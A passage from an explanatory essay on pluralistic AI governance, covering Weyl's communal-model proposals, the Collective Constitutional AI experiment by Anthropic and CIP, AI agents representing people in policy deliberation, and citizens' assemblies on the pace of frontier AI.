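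### From labelled posts to communal models

*Prosocial Media* extends bridging from notes to everything in a social media feed. Every post would carry a label naming at least one of the reader's communities that broadly accepts it or is divided over it. A Republican might see that a post unites Republicans but divides Americans as a whole. The system could also tell a bus driver that a post divides her, because her church likes it and her union doesn't.

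Posts would earn attention by uniting a community or by fairly representing one side of a division within it. Each community's score for a post would be multiplied by the reader's devotion to that community and by a weight that the community can pay to raise. Suppose the driver's devotion is 0.5 to her church, 0.3 to her union and 0.2 to her city. A post about voluntary shifts scores 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 with them, and a post about the hospital bus scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. With equal weights, and leaving out her personal score, the hospital post leads by 0.65 to 0.47. If the union pays to quadruple its weight, the post about shifts leads by 1.28 to 1.19. Weyl and colleagues want to subsidise communities that can't afford this, but a rich community would still have an advantage unrelated to bridging.

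Communal models would bring the same approach to chatbots. A universal chatbot would give the driver and her bishop the same answer about Sunday buses. A personalised one might learn that she is tired of weekend work and give her reasons to refuse it. That may suit her, but she wouldn't know what it had told anyone else, so it would add little to common knowledge. If a communal model gave her and her fellow members the same account of where their groups agree and differ, they could argue from a shared starting point.

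The July 2026 essay gives communal models only a few sentences and reports no prototype or trial. Weyl and colleagues also call the system in *Prosocial Media* "speculative and untested". The most similar working system they describe is Talk to the City, a 2023 project by the AI Objectives Institute, which groups people's comments on a public issue and lets users converse with a model of each group of opinions. But a union has members, elections and a history, which a group of similar comments lacks. A communal model would need a reliable account of what the union thinks, and the essay doesn't explain where that account would come from.

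### How agreement can mislead

Agreement between groups is good evidence only if they reached it separately. Suppose the 50 drivers and the 50 churchgoers take their passenger figures from the same local newspaper, so that errors have a correlation of 0.3 even between people from different groups. The 100 people then count as about 2.5 independent ones, down from 3.9, and most of the benefit of mixing the groups is lost. Community Notes has a good record on accuracy where people have checked. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite medical professionals who judged 97 per cent of 205 notes about covid-19 to be accurate. They add that notes often rely on professional fact-checkers, so bridging doesn't account for all of this accuracy. Bridging can also hide a true claim that one side refuses to accept.

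Minorities get less protection than the hospital bus example suggests. Suppose all 30 people in the smaller group support a third statement, that every Sunday bus must have a wheelchair ramp, and 21 of the other 70 agree. The statement has the support of 51 people out of 100, but the product of the two groups' support rates is only 0.30, so it ranks below the hospital bus. The majority can therefore hold back something the minority needs, just as the minority could block a full service. A minority too small to form its own opinion group gets no special protection.

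One answer is to keep basic rights out of the ranking, as Weyl and his co-authors did in 2021 when they put human goals inside a human rights framework. Taiwan's constitutional court did this for marriage when it ruled in 2017 that same-sex couples must be able to marry. People looking for common ground could then shape the law without having to establish the right.

The choice of groups can decide the result too. If the same 100 people are sorted by age into two groups of 50, A might have 35 supporters in one group and 34 in the other, while B has 30 in each. A would then score 0.48 and B would still score 0.36, so A would now win without anyone changing their vote. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group*, there is no one "right way" to detect the groups.

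This problem also arises in practice. Gelauff studied 119 Polis conversations and could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data, partly because the software builds each grouping on the one before. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, he got a different number in 42. He doesn't claim his numbers are better. Conveners also influence what people can agree on, since they wrote a median of 23 opening statements and could reject any that participants submitted. The software's normal priority rule favors statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports has 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposes, other things being equal.

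*Prosocial Media* proposes that the platform detect communities from its data and decide who legitimately represents each one, although members could vote to replace that person. If a communal model were built the same way, an AI company would decide who speaks for a congregation.

### Weyl's replies

Weyl anticipated several of these objections in 2022, including the charge that pluralism is too vague to produce definite rules. He replied that pluralists need not agree on one formula. They only need to find a family of rules that they all prefer to simple majority voting or a pure market. The bus example partly supports him, because the product and correlation formulas both choose B. But both formulas take the groups of 70 and 30 as given, and agreeing on a formula won't help people who disagree about the groups.

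Weyl worries about manipulation because his rules in effect penalize close relationships. Friends would have a reason to hide their friendship, and a union could pose as two unrelated clubs. His remedy is to also give people a reason to show their ties. A union that wants control over its own affairs has to prove that it is united, and a member who wants standing in the union has to be seen to belong. He points out that few white men try to pass as black women to benefit from affirmative action, because they would lose more than they gained. This reply is sensible where people have reputations to protect, but it is much weaker for invented accounts, which have no standing to lose.

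Weyl responds more briefly to three other worries. Trying out new institutions on a whole country would be reckless, so he would start with cities, churches and companies. Measuring everyone's social ties could require a central authority that sees all of them, but he expects that many of the calculations can run on scattered, mostly private data. The rules may also be too complicated for people to accept. He calls this perhaps the most serious challenge, but replies that people already live with complicated rules and that the US constitution must have looked fairly opaque when it was new.

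Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial that bears on that last worry. In it, Venkat showed summaries of opinion produced by Polis and by other methods to a nationally representative sample. Participants felt better represented by a summary produced with a method from social choice theory than by the one from Polis.

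## What happened when the public helped set AI behaviour

In 2023 about a thousand Americans used Polis to choose rules for a chatbot, and the AI company Anthropic trained a model on those rules. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, with Anthropic. Weyl didn't run it, but it applied one of his favourite methods to a language model.

Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang launched CIP in early 2023, although TIME names only Siddarth and Huang as founders. Siddarth had worked at Microsoft and was the lead author of *How AI Fails Us*, written with Weyl and five others. Microsoft Research lists CIP as an outside collaborator of Weyl's group. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) thanks Weyl and 13 other people for support and guidance. These connections do not make CIP's work Weyl's own. Audrey Tang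 was more directly involved, as a member of the team behind CIP's alignment assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate or vote on how AI should behave or be governed.

In *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) argued that a few laboratories, suppliers, investors and policymakers hold most of the power over AI's direction, so it wanted these assemblies to take public input straight to them within months. According to CIP's *Alignment Assemblies*, its 2023 programme included a project with OpenAI to rank the AI risks that most worry Americans, and one with Creative Commons on the use of openly licensed work in AI training.

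### How votes became a constitution

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic's staff had put together the existing one. For the new one, Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. The invitation was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

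The team supplied 21 opening statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's own principles. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. They submitted 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, as well as some sensible requests that a constitution can't deliver, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

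Polis divided the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other, and the team scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team kept the 95 highest-scoring statements. The lowest score among them was about 0.72, equivalent to 85 per cent agreement in each group. The hospital bus, with 60 per cent agreement in each group and a score of 0.36, would have been excluded. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the team would have kept statements with less agreement.

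*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the experiment promising but objects that it is a form of majority rule. That is unfair to the scoring, which requires far more than a bare majority in both groups, but it is a reasonable worry for small minorities. If a tenth of each group opposes a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and easily qualifies for inclusion.

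Finally, the team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles, and learns from the revisions. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices replace human ratings in reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

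### How the two models differed

The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on preventing bad behaviour. Anthropic had borrowed from published documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas the public mostly wrote its own principles, though one resembles Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics.

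The public's model was about as capable as Anthropic's. It scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, against 72.4 for Anthropic's, and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, against 85.2. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. They slightly preferred Anthropic's model on harmlessness, but the difference was barely statistically significant, equivalent to being preferred in about 53 comparisons out of 100.

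The clearest difference was in social bias. The team tested whether each model relied on stereotypes when a passage didn't give enough information to answer a question. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principles. These results are encouraging, but they come from one test of one pair of models.

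On a test of political opinions, the answers from the public's model resembled Americans' opinions slightly less than those from Anthropic's version, by 2 to 3 percentage points, at every point from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give political opinions. If so, its behaviour was consistent with the public's request for impartiality, and the public had never asked for a chatbot that shared its politics. The public's model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while Anthropic's version refused to answer.

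The model changed in directions one would expect from its constitution, but neither result shows how faithfully it follows that constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such a model obeys any particular principle.

They were also struck by how much people agreed. They measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing. The median score was 0.25, which is what a statement gets if 80 per cent agree and 5 per cent disagree. They suggested that public participation could "potentially transcend partisan divides". That seems optimistic, because participants voted on general statements without discussing them and never had to choose between two they liked. The team left such conflicts to the model. A principle of impartiality gives the model little help with the bus driver's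 question about a sick-out, because someone could defend either a refusal or a full answer as impartial.

Researchers have since tried to collect more than votes from participants. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that builds a constitution from people's general values and the reasons they give for their choices. In a survey, people overwhelmingly preferred this constitution to one that an earlier method had inferred from choices between answers.

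### What companies and governments did next

TIME reported that Anthropic added the public's principle about people with disabilities to the rules for the live version of Claude. Huang left CIP in September 2024 to join the Anthropic team that had worked on the experiment.

The public's part in writing Claude's rules then seems to have shrunk. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. The company can clearly reach people when it wants to, since Landemore also notes that in 2025 it had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it.

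Landemore is equally disappointed with OpenAI. She advised the company on a 2023 programme that paid ten teams to test ways of collecting public input, and says it never amounted to anything close to what the company's reach could support. In 2025, OpenAI ran a smaller exercise, surveying about 1,000 people worldwide on the document that describes how its models should behave, and adopted some changes.

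Taiwan's government had more power to act on what people told it. Tang says that in March 2024 the digital ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and chose 447 of the respondents to mirror the population. They met online to discuss deepfake advertisements used in scams, at 44 virtual tables of about ten people, where software transcribed and summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet people to speak. A table could put forward an idea only if everyone there found it acceptable.

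That rule is strict. If one person in ten can't accept a proposal and nobody changes their mind, the chance that a random table of ten has no objector is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so only about 15 of the 44 tables would pass the proposal. The rule gives even scattered minorities some protection, which the Polis score doesn't. In July 2024 Taiwan's parliament passed a fraud law that makes advertising platforms verify who is paying for advertisements. The assembly may have helped, but few people defend scams, and a law might have passed without it.

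CIP also runs the Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations, each with about a thousand people from dozens of countries rather than one. The answers can inform companies and governments, but neither has to act on them.

### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Collective Constitutional AI fits awkwardly with Weyl's philosophy because it drew on many people but still produced one constitution for one chatbot. It used bridging to choose the rules, but the groups were clusters of people who voted similarly, and no union or congregation took part as a body. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three other ways a model could handle people's differences.

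An Overton pluralistic model gives the range of reasonable answers. If asked about Sunday buses, it would set out the arguments for a day of rest, for voluntary shifts and for getting cleaners to the hospital. A steerable model answers from a chosen perspective, such as the union's. A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of views in a population, so if 60 per cent of the city wants Sunday buses, about 60 per cent of the model's answers favour them.

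Matching a population is useful for simulating a survey, but it is less useful for the bus driver, who asks once and gets one side or the other by chance. Weyl's communal models would combine showing a range of views with steering, since the range would come from the driver's own groups. The public's model in the Anthropic experiment did none of these things especially well, and it often declined to answer political questions.

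Zhang, Milli and colleagues, in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), found that the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India varied much more than the responses of 21 models. Ordinary training on human choices does little to correct this, because people can choose only among the answers they are shown. If every answer about Sunday buses treats them only as a scheduling problem, a churchgoer cannot show through their choice that the issue is also about worship.

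To address this, they prompted a model to produce deliberately different answers before asking people to choose. They collected nearly 200,000 comparisons this way from people in the five countries and released them as the Community Alignment dataset. The dataset gives developers better data for serving people who disagree, but developers still have to decide whose preferences to apply when one answer affects everybody.

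### Agents that speak for people

Another approach gives each person an AI representative. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind. Each of 746 Americans took part in three exercises to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance. In one exercise, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself.

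On average, participants rated speaking for themselves 7.6 out of 10, having an agent 6.9 and the single model 6.1. By these ratings, the agents closed a little over half the gap between the single model and direct participation. Anthis and colleagues emphasise higher figures, 68 per cent from a separate satisfaction questionnaire and 82 per cent for fairness. Most people thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

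That complaint may have had a basis. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, the team measured influence by comparing the budget a person wanted with the one the group adopted. If someone wanted shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group chose 25 for each, the differences add up to 40, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80. Agents got closer to what their person wanted when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, when they spoke later, and when they ran on Claude. So a bus driver who told her agent to be brief and polite would lose ground to someone who told theirs to be stubborn.

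In an earlier stage of the same research, the agents only had to write a policy statement. They agreed at the first opportunity, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied. The team switched to budgets because money for one priority had to come from another. The Americans who wrote Anthropic's public constitution faced no such constraint, which may be one reason they agreed so much.

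The human study also has an important gap, because participants never discussed anything with other people. Asked whether they would prefer agents or a discussion with other people, they split evenly. About 80 per cent were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, which seems right on this evidence.

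### Who keeps the decision

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that such projects can fall short of democratic legitimacy. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, Huang and colleagues chose the participants, the opening statements and the cut-off, and Anthropic was free to ignore the result. Huang and colleagues themselves warned against treating their sample as the will of the American public, and against letting public input on a chatbot's behaviour distract from questions about how companies are run.

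Austin (2026) proposes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that any democratic system for governing AI should at least be representative, transparent and accountable. By that standard, the experiment was fairly representative of American adults, though not of those unfamiliar with AI, and unusually transparent, since the team published its data and code. It was not accountable, because participants could do nothing if Anthropic dropped their rules.

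One reply is that a fair procedure can give rules some legitimacy even among people who dislike them. Huang and colleagues take this idea from Iason Gabriel, and point out that every participant could vote and propose statements on equal terms. Landemore answers a similar objection with a historical comparison. She wants AI companies to use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people on a global constitution for AI, and concedes that the result would have limited legitimacy. But she argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. This is a good answer to the complaint that a sample is incomplete, but a weaker one to the complaint about power, because women eventually won votes that could remove a government, whereas Claude's users can't vote out Anthropic's board.

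Landemore's plan partly deals with this by adding slower stages. People would deliberate online with one another, and then local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global one that could amend or replace the chatbot-assisted draft. The final document would not be legally enforceable. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but face some consequences for violating.

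A company that consults the public also chooses what to ask. Anthropic asked people what rules its chatbot should follow, but not whether it should build more powerful ones. Austin cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place.

Landemore (2026), writing with Tang in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, also proposes a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development. It would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments. The proposal followed a week in September when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators close access to their systems. Landemore and Tang think such promises are not enough, because each company fears its rivals and the US and Chinese governments fear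 each other.

Landemore and Tang's argument depends on a game called the stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, and then the others go hungry. Suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two laboratories, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A laboratory then does better by slowing down if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above three quarters. So it needs assurance about its rival, but doesn't need to be forced. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who work for the laboratories, and judge them against the laboratories' own limits, can't reassure a rival government. An assembly independent of all of them might be more credible.

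If a laboratory gains more by racing while its rival slows down than it would from a shared slowdown, it does better by racing whatever it expects the rival to do, and assurances that the rival will slow down won't change that. Landemore and Tang believe a lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. A government that expects to win safely will disagree, and the assembly would have to persuade it.

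Assemblies are also too slow to meet every time a laboratory finishes a model. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that they could set limits in advance for officials to observe in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. That would give the public more power than Anthropic's experiment did, if governments and companies accepted the limits. But citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lot, as individuals, so the bus driver's union and congregation would not have seats even if she were chosen.
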